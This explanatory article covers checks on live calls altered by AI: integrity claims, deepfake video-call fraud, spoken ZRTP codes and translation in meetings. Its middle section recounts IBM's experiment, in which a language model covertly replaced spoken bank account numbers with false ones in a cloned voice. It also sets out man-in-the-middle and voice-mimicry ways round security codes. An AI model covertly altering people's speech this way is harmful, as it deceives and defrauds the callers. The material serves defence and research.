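# Verifying that live video and audio have not been altered in transit when AI processes the channel

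## What it means for a live AI-processed channel to be unaltered

A live channel carries video or audio fast enough for people to answer each other or follow an event as it happens. Telephone calls, video meetings and streamed speeches all use live channels. Verifying such a channel means determining how closely the video and audio that arrive match what happened in front of the camera and microphone.

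Telephone and television equipment has always changed the signal in transit, mostly by losing part of it, but current software also adds to the signal. An *AI layer* is software in a live channel that uses a learned model to change the picture or sound, for example to remove noise, improve a face or translate speech. Several such layers may act on one ordinary meeting, so nearly every live stream has been altered in some way.

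Tools for checking stored images start from a simpler distinction than live channels allow. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of a longer research report, distinguishes content captured by a camera or microphone from content generated or modified by AI tools. A video call with AI noise removal fits both categories, because a microphone captured the speech and AI modified it. "Unaltered" therefore needs a more detailed definition for live channels, which is easiest to develop by following a short piece of speech along its route.

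### One second of a call

Suppose a finance director tells a clerk over a video call, "Pay the Lisbon supplier 40,000 euros, but not before Friday." The words "but not before" take about a second to say. In that time, a webcam running at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 83 megabytes of raw picture, and a microphone sampling 48,000 times a second produces about 96 kilobytes of sound. *RTP Taxonomy* (Lennox, 2015) gives standard names to the stages that media passes through in RTP, the protocol that carries the media of most internet calls. The sequence starts with a physical stimulus (here light and sound waves), which media capture converts into a raw stream.

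AI layers first act on the director's own computer. A noise-removal model estimates which parts of the sound are speech and turns down the rest. Another model may redraw the eyes so that the director seems to look into the lens, and a third may relight the face or smooth the skin. An encoder then compresses the result. A call running at 1.5 megabits a second can carry about 190 kilobytes in our second, less than a four-hundredth of the raw picture. Ordinary video compression reaches this size by discarding fine detail and predicting each frame from its neighbours, so the received pixels differ from the captured ones even in a call without any AI.

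Generative compression goes further. The sender transmits one normal picture of the face and, for each later frame, a compact description of how the head, eyes and lips have moved. A model at the receiving end uses the picture and the descriptions to generate the later frames. When the clerk watches the speaker's mouth form the word "not", the model has generated that image of the mouth, guided by measurements of the real one.

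The packets travel from the director's computer across the network to a meeting server. Some servers only copy each participant's packets to everyone else, while others decode the streams to mix, caption, sharpen or translate them. A typical translation layer turns speech into text, translates the text and synthesises a new voice in the second language, so none of the original sound wave remains. In a broadcast, servers at this stage produce several versions of the stream for different screens and connection speeds. A content delivery network, which is a set of storage machines in many places, then sends them to viewers in pieces a few seconds long.

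The last processing happens on the clerk's device, which decodes the stream. If packets are missing, a model may fill the gap with plausible sound. The device may also upscale a small picture, using a model to add detail that the transmitted picture lacked. By the time the loudspeaker plays "but not before", half a dozen programs from several companies may have rewritten the sound, each for a legitimate reason.

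### Five claims behind the word "unaltered"

*Bit integrity* means that the received data are exactly the data that someone signed or sent. It is the strictest of the claims and the easiest for a machine to check. *Declared-change integrity* allows changes, but only from steps that the sender or the service disclosed. *Fidelity of meaning* means that the processed stream still conveys what the speaker said and did. *Source authenticity* means that the stream started as a recording of a real scene by a real camera or microphone. *Liveness* means that a real person is present and responding now.

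A stream can pass the strictest of these tests and still fail another, as the director's sentence shows. They therefore test separate properties, though people often treat them as degrees of one.

| What happens to the instruction | Bit integrity | Declared-change integrity | Fidelity of meaning | Source authenticity | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server compresses the signed stream again, a step the service discloses, and every word stays clear | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds |
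| The director's software removes noise, a disclosed step, and the word "not" disappears with it; the device then signs the result | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| The server smooths the director's skin without telling anyone | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Someone plays last month's genuine recording of the instruction, byte for byte | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |
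| Fraudsters play an invented video of the director, which arrives untouched | holds | holds | does not arise | fails | fails |

The lost "not" is the most difficult case for anyone designing a check. The clerk hears "but before Friday", which is grammatical but reverses the instruction. Bit integrity holds because the check starts after the software has removed the word. If the microphone had signed the raw sound, the check would have failed, but it would also have failed if the software had removed only the hum of a fan. Neither bit integrity nor declared-change integrity can distinguish these two changes, the latter because "noise removal" truthfully describes both.

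A real-time deepfake, a synthetic face or voice generated fast enough for conversation, is harder to classify under this scheme. It fails source authenticity because the face is false, but it meets the bare definition of liveness because a living fraudster hears the clerk's questions and answers them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real-time face swap transfers the movements of the person driving it, so checks that look only for movement are insufficient. Liveness tests on calls also have to establish that the person responding is the person in the picture.

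The five claims don't cover identity or truth. All five can hold when a stranger joins the meeting under the director's name, provided the camera records what is in front of it and the stream is untouched. They can also hold when the real director lies about the supplier. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which checks whether its content depicts what it claims to depict. A photograph may carry accurate data on its time and place and still not support its caption.

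### Four positions for an adversary

What a check is worth depends on which part of the route the adversary controls. Four positions cover the cases.

An adversary at the *source* decides what enters the channel. This may be a dishonest caller or malicious software on an honest caller's machine. A common tool is a virtual camera, software that presents itself to the calling application as a physical camera. Firc and colleagues observe that a fraudster who uses one to show a face swap doesn't need to compromise a server or tamper with the network. Such input still counts as media under a late draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document that became *RTP Taxonomy*, which defines media as a sequence of synthetic or physical stimuli in digital form. The transport system carries both kinds in the same way.

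An adversary at the *processing server* controls a machine that handles the decoded media. This position is the hardest to police in an AI-processed channel because the server is supposed to change the stream. The adversary may be an intruder, a dishonest employee or the operator itself. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, is one attempt to reduce how much users must trust the server.

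An adversary in the *network* position controls something that carries the packets, such as a wireless access point, an internet provider or a delivery network. Without encryption, the adversary can read and replace the contents. With properly authenticated encryption, the adversary can still delay or drop packets and observe their size and timing, but cannot change the contents without detection. An adversary who sits between two parties, whether on the network or at a server, and can read, change or replace what passes is a *man in the middle*. IBM researchers gave a language model this role when they altered spoken bank details during a live call.

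At the *receiver*, the adversary controls the device that decodes, displays and checks the stream. Earlier safeguards no longer protect it there, because malicious software can change the picture after a successful check or show a symbol indicating success without performing any check. In a broadcast, the adversary may also be a viewer who saves a genuine stream, edits it and passes it on.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

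Cryptography provides the tools against adversaries on the network and, to some extent, on servers. The basic tool is the *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash. For a well-designed function such as SHA-256, which outputs 256 bits, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

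A hash alone does not stop an adversary, who can change the data and compute a new hash to match. The adversary cannot do the same with a *digital signature*, a value made with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the data. A toy example with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator shows how this works.

Computers store the text 40000 as five bytes with the values 52, 48, 48, 48 and 48. The toy hash adds these values to get 244, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 24. The director's device holds the private key 23 and publishes the public key, the pair 7 and 55. To sign, the device raises the hash to the power 23 and takes the remainder after division by 55. It sends the result, 19, with the message as the signature. The clerk's device raises 19 to the power 7, takes the remainder after division by 55 and gets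 24 back. It also computes the hash of the bytes that arrived. That hash is also 24, so the check succeeds.

If someone on the network changes the 4 to a 9, the first byte goes from 52 to 57, the sum to 249 and the hash to 29. The signature still yields 24, so the check fails. Making a signature that yields 29 requires the private key. This toy example is insecure because anyone can factor 55 into 5 and 11 and work out that key, and because a plain sum stays the same when two digits swap places. Real signatures of this type commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits and a cryptographic hash function.

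In a call, the signature would cover the compressed video and audio, and any change to those bytes would break it, whatever the change's size or purpose. A server that reduces fan noise would break the signature, as would one that changes a spoken amount. Designers who want both signatures and AI processing must therefore either sign again after each step, which shifts trust to whoever did the processing, or attach a signed record of what each step did.

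Signing every packet of a call is slow, so calls mostly use a *message authentication code* instead, a short value computed from the data and a secret key that both ends share. Changing a byte invalidates the code, just as it would a signature. But because the receiver has the same key and could have made the code too, the receiver can't use it to convince an outsider of what the sender said. If a meeting server ends one protected connection and opens another, it checks the codes on incoming packets and computes new ones for outgoing packets. A valid code at the clerk's device then shows that the server sent those bytes, but not whether they match what the director's computer sent to the server.

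A public key is only a number, so the clerk needs some reason to connect it with the director. A *certificate* supplies one by stating that a given key belongs to a given name, and it is signed by an organisation that the receiving software already trusts. The name is often that of a company or a web domain, in which case the certificate does not identify the person at the camera.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a recording is live, because one signed last month still passes the check today. *Challenge-response* deals with this by making an unpredictable request and checking the reply. In the cryptographic form, one device sends a random number that it has never used before, and the other signs it. The reply shows that the private key is available now, since an old recording contains no signature over the new number. In the human form, the caller has to do something unexpected,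 such as turn to one side, as a check for a live person.

All of these checks assume that the private key stays private and signs only what it should. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), the Microsoft research report behind the summary quoted earlier, proposes, among other directions, strengthening devices at the edge of the network with secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that can guard such keys. Even with a guarded key, a device will still sign a feed from a false source if the signing software accepts it.

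### The Hong Kong video-call fraud

The best-known video-call fraud involved no reported alteration in transit. On 29 January 2024, Hong Kong police received a report from a multinational company that had lost about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) in 15 transfers. According to HKFP (2024), which carried an AFP report, the victim worked in the finance department and the fraudsters posed as the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. Several people appeared in the video conference, and all except the victim were impersonations. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had taken public video and audio of the people they impersonated from YouTube and used deepfakes to imitate their voices.

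The company was Arup, a British engineering and design firm, which confirmed to Prakash (2024) that the callers had used fake voices and images. Prakash's article, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, puts the loss at 25.6 million dollars. The employee was suspicious at first but set his doubts aside. He discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office in Britain.

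Arup also said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, suggests the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. The term fits the five claims well. The fraudsters' stream was false at its source and didn't need to be altered afterwards, so any encryption on the call could have worked as designed and delivered the stream to the employee unchanged.

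The conference was probably not live either. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, gives the police reconstruction. A phishing email invited the employee to a group conference about confidential transactions. The conference was a recording made from public clips, and the two sides did not interact. After giving the instruction, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts.

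That detail affects how much the case can prove. Firc and colleagues, like many others, cite it when they introduce the danger of real-time face swaps, but according to the police account, the fraudsters did not need a face that could respond. A direct question from the employee might have gone unanswered. That account is what the police believed partway through their investigation, which the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis* describes as still open in late 2025.

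Later cases more closely resemble conversation. According to the Hong Kong Government, an employee of a trading company lost almost HK$4 million in May 2024 after spending nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a false chief financial officer. There too, the police believed that the fraudster had played altered public footage. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced the indictment of three people over a scheme worth about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports the allegation that they targeted thousands of companies, first sending an email in the chief executive's name and then making a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the image. No court has yet tested these charges. The alleged method does not require access to a victim's network.

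Intact delivery gave the victims of these frauds no protection. But these cases don't show that alteration in transit is rare. A company that has paid the wrong account eventually notices and calls the police, whereas a participant whose words were changed slightly on a server may never find out.

### Reading a detector's error rates

Where the source may be false, checks have to examine the caller's face, voice or behaviour. These checks return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as an attack. The result can be wrong through a *missed attack*, where a fake passes as genuine, or a *false rejection*, where the system turns away a genuine caller. Biometric testing standards call the rates of these errors APCER and BPCER, respectively. Moving the threshold to reduce one rate normally increases the other.

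In a small study by Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology, six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions with a real-time face swap. The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent). Its overall accuracy of 94.4 per cent does not show the difference between these two error rates. With only four rejections among six people, the true rate of false rejections could easily be half or double the measured one. The researchers excluded sessions that timed out and did not count them, so the rates describe only completed sessions.

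Researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine sample, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The Brno data contain 2,592 (72 × 36) possible pairs of an attack and a genuine session. When the volunteers sat still, one of the study's detectors reached an AUC of 0.878, which means it ordered about 316 of those pairs wrongly. When the volunteers performed requested movements, the AUC rose to 0.988 and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to about 31.

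The chance that a particular alarm is right depends on how common attacks are, so it can't be calculated from these figures alone. If the Brno error rates are accurate, then in 100,000 calls of which 100 are attacks, the system would catch about 97 of the attacks and also reject about 11,100 genuine callers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If a company instead checks only unexpected calls that ask for money, and one in ten of those is an attack, about half of the alarms would be real at the same error rates.

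## Encrypted calls and spoken security codes

In February 2024 IBM published an experiment in which software changed what two honest people told each other during a live call. Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes a program that ran between the speakers, turned their speech into text and gave the text to a large language model, which looked for bank details. The program passed on sentences without bank details unchanged. When a speaker gave an account number, it substituted a false one and played the sentence in a clone of that speaker's voice. In the published recordings, one person reads out the digits one to six and the other hears "1-2-hack".

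Both people on such a call are real and are answering each other, whereas the colleagues on screen in the Hong Kong fraud were fake. Only a few words are altered. Lee argues that this is harder to detect than a fake voice used for a whole conversation, because the context around the false number is genuine.

The program relied on remote services, so some replies came late, and the researchers covered the gaps with phrases such as asking for a second to look the number up. Its success also depended on how well the cloned voice matched the speaker's tone and pace. Lee thought both problems could be fixed, but expected that conversations with set protocols would demand much more skill from an attacker. The account shows that the substitution is possible, but it includes no listening test to measure how often people would notice. Speech models have since become fast enough for ordinary spoken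 conversation, so a listener in 2026 can't rely on a pause to reveal the substitution.

Lee advises paraphrasing and repeating sensitive details when something sounds wrong, keeping software updated, avoiding suspicious links and attachments, and using trusted devices and services. Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* explains the first suggestion by saying that chatbots still struggle with conversational cues. But in IBM's own test, when one speaker asked the other to repeat "it", the model correctly resolved "it" to the account number and changed the answer again. Repetition within the call is therefore weaker evidence than confirmation through another channel, which is how the Arup employee eventually discovered the Hong Kong fraud.

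An attacker first needs access to the conversation. Lee names malicious software on a victim's phone, a malicious or compromised internet calling service, and a trick in which the attacker phones two people at once and connects them. *End-to-end encryption*, in which only the participants' devices hold the keys to the call, is meant to protect against a malicious or compromised service. Whether it does depends on how the devices obtained their keys.

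### How two phones agree a key

Two phones that have never been in contact can create a shared secret over a public network using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A toy version uses two public numbers, 47 and 5. The finance director's phone picks a secret number, 9, raises 5 to the power 9 and divides by 47. It sends the remainder, 40, to the clerk's phone. The clerk's phone picks 14, does the same calculation and sends back 27.

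The director's phone now raises 27 to the power 9, divides by 47 and gets a remainder of 34. The clerk's phone raises 40 to the power 14, divides by 47 and also gets 34. Both phones can derive encryption keys from that number. An eavesdropper has seen 47, 5, 40 and 27 but neither secret. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems prevent this with much larger numbers, some with more than 900 digits, or with a related calculation on elliptic curves.

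The exchange protects against someone who only listens, but it doesn't let either phone check who sent the number it received. Suppose an adversary in the middle picks the secret number 4, which gives a public value of 14, and sends 14 to each phone in place of the other's value. The director's phone then calculates a shared secret of 4, and the clerk's phone calculates 12. The adversary can calculate both. The adversary decrypts the director's speech with one key, listens to it or changes it, and encrypts it again with the other key for the clerk. Each phone correctly reports an encrypted call, and every message authentication code is valid.

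*Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (Schürmann, Kabus and colleagues, 2017) describes a demonstration of this position built at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The test server connected two callers through a recording program while each caller's screen still showed the other's expected address. The one visible difference was the code, which was "utd9" for the director's counterpart in the paper's example and "bz4f" for the person at the other end.

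Spoken security codes are *short authentication strings*, a few characters or words derived from a call's keys. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) specifies a widely used way of producing them for internet calls. Both phones show the same string if they share one secret. A man in the middle holds a separate secret with each phone, so the strings almost always differ, and the callers can discover this by reading them to each other. The method needs no certificates and no trusted company to vouch for anyone's key.

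### Why two words are enough

A 16-bit string has 65,536 possible values. ZRTP applications can display it as two words, each from a list of 256. In a plain Diffie-Hellman exchange, a string this short would not be secure. The man in the middle could collect both phones' public values, try many values of his own on each side, and send a pair that produced matching strings. With 256 candidates on each side, there are 65,536 pairs to compare, so one match is expected on average, and a computer can do this almost instantly.

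ZRTP prevents the search by making one phone commit to its public value in advance. The phone that starts the exchange sends only a hash of its public value, and the other phone replies with its own public value. The first phone then reveals the value it hashed, and the second phone recalculates the hash and ends the exchange if it doesn't match. Someone in the middle has to choose his values before he knows those of either phone, so he gets only one blind attempt, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success (about 0.0015 per cent).

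An attacker gains little by trying again on other calls. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one success is about 1.5 per cent, and on practically all of those calls the two parties would see different codes and could detect the attack by comparing them. Zimmermann and colleagues stress this risk of exposure because an attacker who values secrecy can't tolerate many failures.

Callers don't need to compare security codes on every call. After a call, both phones save a secret derived from it and mix that secret into the next key exchange. An adversary who was absent from the first call doesn't have the secret and can't take part in later calls unnoticed. A secret stolen from a phone is useful only for the next call, because the phones replace it every time. A caller who changes phones loses the secret, and the software then has to ask for a new comparison because it can't distinguish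 a lost secret from an attack.

### Reading the code over the channel under test

The calculation holds only if callers notice a mismatch and the voice reading the code belongs to the person at the other end. Callers read the code over the same call they are trying to verify, so an adversary who can replace a bank account number in a cloned voice can in principle also replace two code words.

In 2011, Zimmermann and colleagues thought this objection was overrated. The attacker doesn't know when the callers will read the code, which of them will read it, or how they will work the words into the conversation. On a video call, the attacker would also have to match the lip movements. The callers don't have to know each other's voices; they only need to notice if the voice reading the code differs from the voice in the rest of the call. However, the specification warns that accepting a code from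 a synthetic voice at the far end is "worse than useless".

Shirvanian and Saxena, in *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (2014), tested how well people detect faked spoken security codes. They made the fakes by rearranging digits or words the victim had already said, and by converting another person's voice to sound like the victim's, using less than three minutes of the victim's earlier speech. In an online survey, thirty volunteers listened to three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether further clips came from the same person.

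The volunteers accepted a completely different voice 18 per cent of the time, converted codes 51 per cent of the time and rearranged codes 78 per cent of the time. They accepted the speaker's genuine codes only 55 per cent of the time when the background noise had changed. That is close to guessing, so the experiment is better evidence of how little a listener can learn from a second or two of speech than of the quality of the imitations.

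Shirvanian and Saxena also tested the argument about lip movements. They replaced the spoken code in a one-minute video with a different code from the same speaker, and only two participants noticed that the sound and lips didn't match. The software's search for the spoken code added between zero and about two seconds of delay. These results weaken two of the 2011 arguments, but the participants were judging clips on a web page, and the study did not test callers who slipped the code words into an unpredictable conversation. All the recordings were in English, which was not the first language of most participants.

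### Comparing codes by ear and by software

In a larger study, *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (2015), Shirvanian and Saxena tested the task over a real internet call with 128 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant called an automated server from a web browser, got to know a speaker's voice and compared spoken codes with codes on the screen. Half had two-word codes and half had four-word codes. They had to accept a call only if both the words and the voice were right, and each person made 64 of these decisions.

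Two years later, in *CCCP* (2017), the same researchers, Shirvanian and Saxena, had software transcribe the spoken code and compare it with the expected one, while the person only judged the voice. They collected 1,188 recordings from 66 online participants, with codes of four and eight words. The table gives error rates from both studies.

| Error | Two words, compared by a person | Four words, compared by a person | Four words, compared by software | Eight words, compared by software |
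|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code accepted | 28% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Different speaker's voice accepted | 40% | 38% | 7% | 12% |
| Converted voice accepted | 44% | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Genuine call rejected | 22% | 25% | 4% on the code, 26% on the voice | 7% on the code, 22% on the voice |

Going from two words to four in theory makes a blind attack 65,536 times less likely to succeed, but in the 2015 study people accepted wrong codes more often when the codes had four words. The study's averages overstate the problem somewhat, because they include codes in which only some of the words were wrong. A failed attack on ZRTP would change every word in about 98 or 99 cases out of 100. When every word was wrong, participants accepted 26 per cent of the two-word codes and 32 per cent of the four-word codes. That increase is smaller than the one in the averages, but both rates are still thousands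 of times higher than the theoretical risk.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to someone discussing a payment. Paid participants working unsupervised may have taken less care, although the researchers replaced a few who had given the same answer throughout. But three-quarters of the decisions involved an attack, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than callers normally do. False alarms matter too. If each side of a call accepts a genuine code 75 per cent of the time and both have to agree, only about 56 per cent of honest calls get through at the first attempt. People who have to redial that often may stop taking the warning seriously.

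Software removed the errors in comparing words, but it also rejected many genuine codes. When every word had to be transcribed correctly, it rejected 25 per cent of genuine four-word codes and 63 per cent of eight-word ones. The researchers therefore let it accept a code if at least half of the words were right, which produced the much lower rejection rates in the table. They equate the security of a relaxed four-word code with that of a two-word code, or 1 chance in 65,536 of accepting a wrong code. The true chance is nearer 1 in 11,000, because the correct words can be any two of the four, but that is still tiny compared with the rate of human error.

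Comparing the 4 per cent rejection rate with the 22 per cent from 2015 also overstates the improvement, because the older figure covers the voice as well as the words. If a listener must still approve the voice, and the two kinds of error are independent, the newer design rejects about 29 per cent of honest calls with four-word codes. The comparison is indirect in any case, because the 2017 participants were native speakers of American English and the researchers excluded six people whose recordings were too noisy.

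The voice remained the weak part of the design. SPIES Lab's *Wiretapping via Mimicry* reports that in follow-up work, automated speaker verification could tell an original speaker from a different one but failed to detect imitated codes. Both the software and people did worst on short codes. These experiments used the voice tools of the mid-2010s, which needed minutes of recorded speech. In 2024, Lee put the requirement at three seconds. The Braunschweig group proposed replacing code words with whole sentences, which are harder to imitate, but Schürmann wrote that this would extend ZRTP's useful life only until speech synthesis could imitate sentences too.

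Mismatched codes are still good evidence that something is wrong, but a matching code read out in a familiar voice is now much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, unless the callers compare the code outside the call.

### When the application makes the mistake

Software can also fail careful callers. Schürmann and colleagues tested Acrobits Softphone, CSipSimple, Jitsi, Linphone for Android, and Signal for Android and iPhone, all of which used ZRTP at the time. Their tests assumed that users compared the codes correctly.

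Linphone failed the test of the advance commitment described above. The protocol was mathematically sound, but the application didn't enforce this step, on which the figure of 1 in 65,536 depends. A man in the middle could keep trying until the application displayed the code he wanted, so two callers could read out identical codes during an intercepted call. The researchers reported the flaw to the developer in 2016, before publishing it.

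Less dramatic failures affected more of the applications. After certain errors in the key exchange, Acrobits Softphone, CSipSimple, Jitsi and Linphone continued the call without ZRTP protection. Someone holding a phone to their ear can easily miss a changed symbol on the screen. Jitsi also displayed an attack warning during some normal calls. The researchers traced these false warnings to a programming error and fixed it. They recommended that applications end the call after a protocol error, label unprotected calls in words as well as symbols, and remember earlier comparisons so that people rarely have to repeat them.

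### Group calls and the services of 2026

ZRTP was designed for calls between two devices. Group calls need keys that many devices can share and that change when someone enters or leaves. *Messaging Layer Security* (MLS), an IETF standard from 2023, gives the group a new shared secret each time its membership changes. *SFrame*, which the IETF standardised in 2024, can use keys from MLS to encrypt each video frame or piece of audio before it leaves the device. The server can then forward the media to the right people without being able to decrypt it.

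With either standard, participants still need to know whose key is whose. MLS relies on a separate service to connect people with their signing keys, and a dishonest service could vouch for a false one. To help detect this, MLS gives members a value they can compare, and an impersonated member's device will show a different one. In SFrame, all participants hold the keys that decrypt a speaker's media, and the same keys can encrypt new media, so a dishonest participant could forge another's contribution. Zoom accepts a similar risk in its own system, as its *7.3.1 Security Goals* excludes the case in which an authorised participant works with a malicious server to pose as someone else in the meeting.

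The main calling applications give users different codes to compare. Signal has dropped ZRTP since the Braunschweig tests. Signal and WhatsApp now derive a 60-digit number from the two users' long-term keys. The users can check it in person by scanning a code, which avoids any channel that an adversary might control. In Zoom's end-to-end encrypted meetings, the participants' applications create the meeting key, and Zoom's *7.3 End-to-End Encryption* describes a "meeting leader security code" that participants can use to check for interception.

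Microsoft Teams still relies on callers reading codes aloud. For one-to-one calls, it derives a 20-digit code from the two devices' certificates, according to a Microsoft explanation quoted by SecurityWeek, and the callers read it to each other. Microsoft's *Use end-to-end encryption for Teams meetings* describes a 16-digit code for group meetings and tells all participants to read it out. In a meeting with the maximum of 200 people, this would take almost 27 minutes at two digits a second. An accidental match between codes this long is extremely unlikely, but the studies of spoken codes suggest that few groups would compare them carefully, and an attacker using an imitated voice can read 16 digits just as well as two words.

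End-to-end encryption is also optional. In Teams, both callers must switch it on for a one-to-one call, and group meetings require a premium licence. Ordinary Teams calls are encrypted in separate stages. TechTarget's *Microsoft adds end-to-end encryption to Teams* explains that Microsoft's cloud can decrypt the data and encrypt it again before sending it on. All Google Meet meetings likewise have what Google calls cloud encryption, which protects data on the way to Google's data centres and inside them.

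### The conflict with AI features on servers

A server can't caption or translate speech that it can't decrypt, so the stronger form of encryption disables many AI features. Microsoft lists live captions, transcription and recording among the features unavailable in end-to-end encrypted Teams calls. Google (2022) says that features such as cloud-based noise cancellation and closed captions don't work under Meet's client-side encryption, in which the customer's organisation controls the keys. FutureCIO's *Zoom Workplace now includes post quantum end to end encryption* reports that Zoom's end-to-end encryption disables features including live transcription and AI Companion, the company's AI assistant.

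Some of the features are missing because the engineering was unfinished. Zoom said its first version of end-to-end encryption also lacked breakout rooms, private chat and meeting reactions, which aren't on FutureCIO's later list. Live transcription is on both lists. For a breakout room, the server only has to send encrypted packets to a smaller group, but a transcription service on a server needs the unencrypted speech.

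The phrase "encrypted in transit" can mislead, because an AI model at the end of an encrypted connection still has to receive readable data. Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* says that data go to AI models run by Zoom or by other companies and that each connection is encrypted. An adversary who controls a machine running one of these models is in the same position as IBM's program, even though every link to that machine is secure.

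Whether AI processing is compatible with end-to-end encryption depends on where the model runs. Noise removal or captioning on a participant's own device is compatible, because the model works on the sound before the device encrypts it or after the device decrypts it. Features that need larger models or combined input from all speakers, most clearly live translation, are harder to move onto participants' devices. Companies are also trying to make processing servers more trustworthy through attestation.

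Telephones cause the same difficulty even when no AI is involved. An ordinary phone line can't take part in Zoom's encryption, so Zoom would have to decrypt the meeting in its data centre for anyone who dialled in. Zoom therefore excludes dial-in callers from its end-to-end encrypted meetings, as does Teams.

### What encryption stops and what it leaves open

With end-to-end encryption and verified keys, an adversary on the network can learn little beyond what Zoom's *2.1 Limitations* lists: who took part, when, for how long and how much data they exchanged. The same is true of a server that only forwards packets, provided the participants have checked their keys through a channel the server doesn't control. Without that check, the server may be a man in the middle. If a captioning or translation service joins the meeting and decrypts the speech, the protection ends at that service, and its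 operator could alter the words before sending them on.

By comparing codes, two people can also detect an attacker who has phoned them both and connected the calls. Each person has a properly encrypted call with the attacker, but the two calls have different keys and therefore different codes. Comparing codes doesn't detect a caller who is using a deepfake, because that caller is a genuine party to the call and the codes match.

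Lee considered a compromised phone or laptop the easiest starting point for an attack like IBM's, and encryption gives no protection there. Malicious software can change the director's words after the microphone captures them and before the calling application encrypts them. It can also change the clerk's incoming audio after decryption. No one has interfered with the key exchange, so the codes match, and even a perfect comparison won't reveal the change. The automated comparison in the 2017 design also fails, because it assumes that the devices are uncompromised. If the clerk suspects such interference, both the clerk and the director have to use different devices to confirm the account number, because a second call between the same two phones would pass through the same software.

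## Live speech translation and enhancement in meetings

Live translation changes a call far more than noise removal or compression does. The listener hears a synthetic voice speaking words the speaker never said, in a language the speaker may not know. Google Meet and Microsoft Teams both offer this in business meetings. Both process the speech on the provider's servers, which need unencrypted audio, so Meet can't translate meetings that use client-side encryption.

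### From one voice to another

Interpreter, the translation feature in Teams, uses the usual chain of speech recognition, text translation and voice synthesis, according to Microsoft. A bot sends the meeting's audio to Microsoft's cloud, where the intermediate text is always English. Italian and French have formal and informal words for "you" but English doesn't, so a model translating an Italian director's words for a French clerk would have to guess which one the director used. Microsoft warns that names, genders and technical terms may come out wrong.

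Google replaced a similar chain with a single model that turns speech directly into translated speech. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes the version that Meet used in late 2025. An encoder summarises the previous ten seconds of speech. A decoder then predicts the translated sound piece by piece, typically using 16 numerical codes for each tenth of a second. The engineers can set how far the translation trails the speaker and usually chose two seconds. A longer delay improved the translation by giving the model more context but made conversation harder. The technology also runs directly on Google's Pixel 10 phones, so translation doesn't always require a server.

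In October 2026, Google moved Meet's speech translation to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which handles 63 languages and lets each participant turn translation on separately (Google, 2026). On 2 December, Google began rolling out the successor, Gemini 4 Live Translate, in Meet and other products (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*).

The companies' delay figures are hard to compare. Google's *How AI made Meet’s language translation possible* says older chains of models often took 10 to 20 seconds, while Misiunas and Ablavatski put the delay of such chains at four to five seconds. Microsoft promises results within five seconds of the start of an utterance, but for its general cloud translation service, not specifically for Teams.

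Both products can imitate the speaker's voice. Google's model preserves intonation, pacing and pitch, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Teams analyses short segments of the speaker's voice during the meeting and builds a similar voice in the other language. Microsoft says it does this with the speaker's consent, but its *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization* lists the simulated voice as the default, so a speaker who doesn't want it has to choose another voice.

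Listeners also cannot reliably identify a speaker by a familiar voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translated voice may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. In a fast discussion, a listener could hear a colleague's suggestion in the finance director's voice.

Participants get some notice of translation. In January 2026 Google (2026) told administrators that everyone in a meeting would see when someone had turned translation on, though this was before the change to individual controls. Teams marks the video of a speaker whose words it is translating. According to its support page, people who aren't using Interpreter also see an indicator, but in June Microsoft (2026) announced that a shimmer effect would appear only to people using it. These notices show that speech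 is being translated, but they don't help a listener identify which sentences might be wrong.

### What remains checkable after translation

A translated stream fails a bit-integrity check by design, because it contains none of the original sound. A signature on German speech therefore can't cover its English translation.

Looser comparisons don't help either. Software can measure how far a compressed picture differs from the original because the two should look alike, but a translation shouldn't sound like the original sentence. Rerunning the translation also can't be relied on to produce the same bytes, because a generative model may produce different words the second time, and the company may have replaced the model in the meantime.

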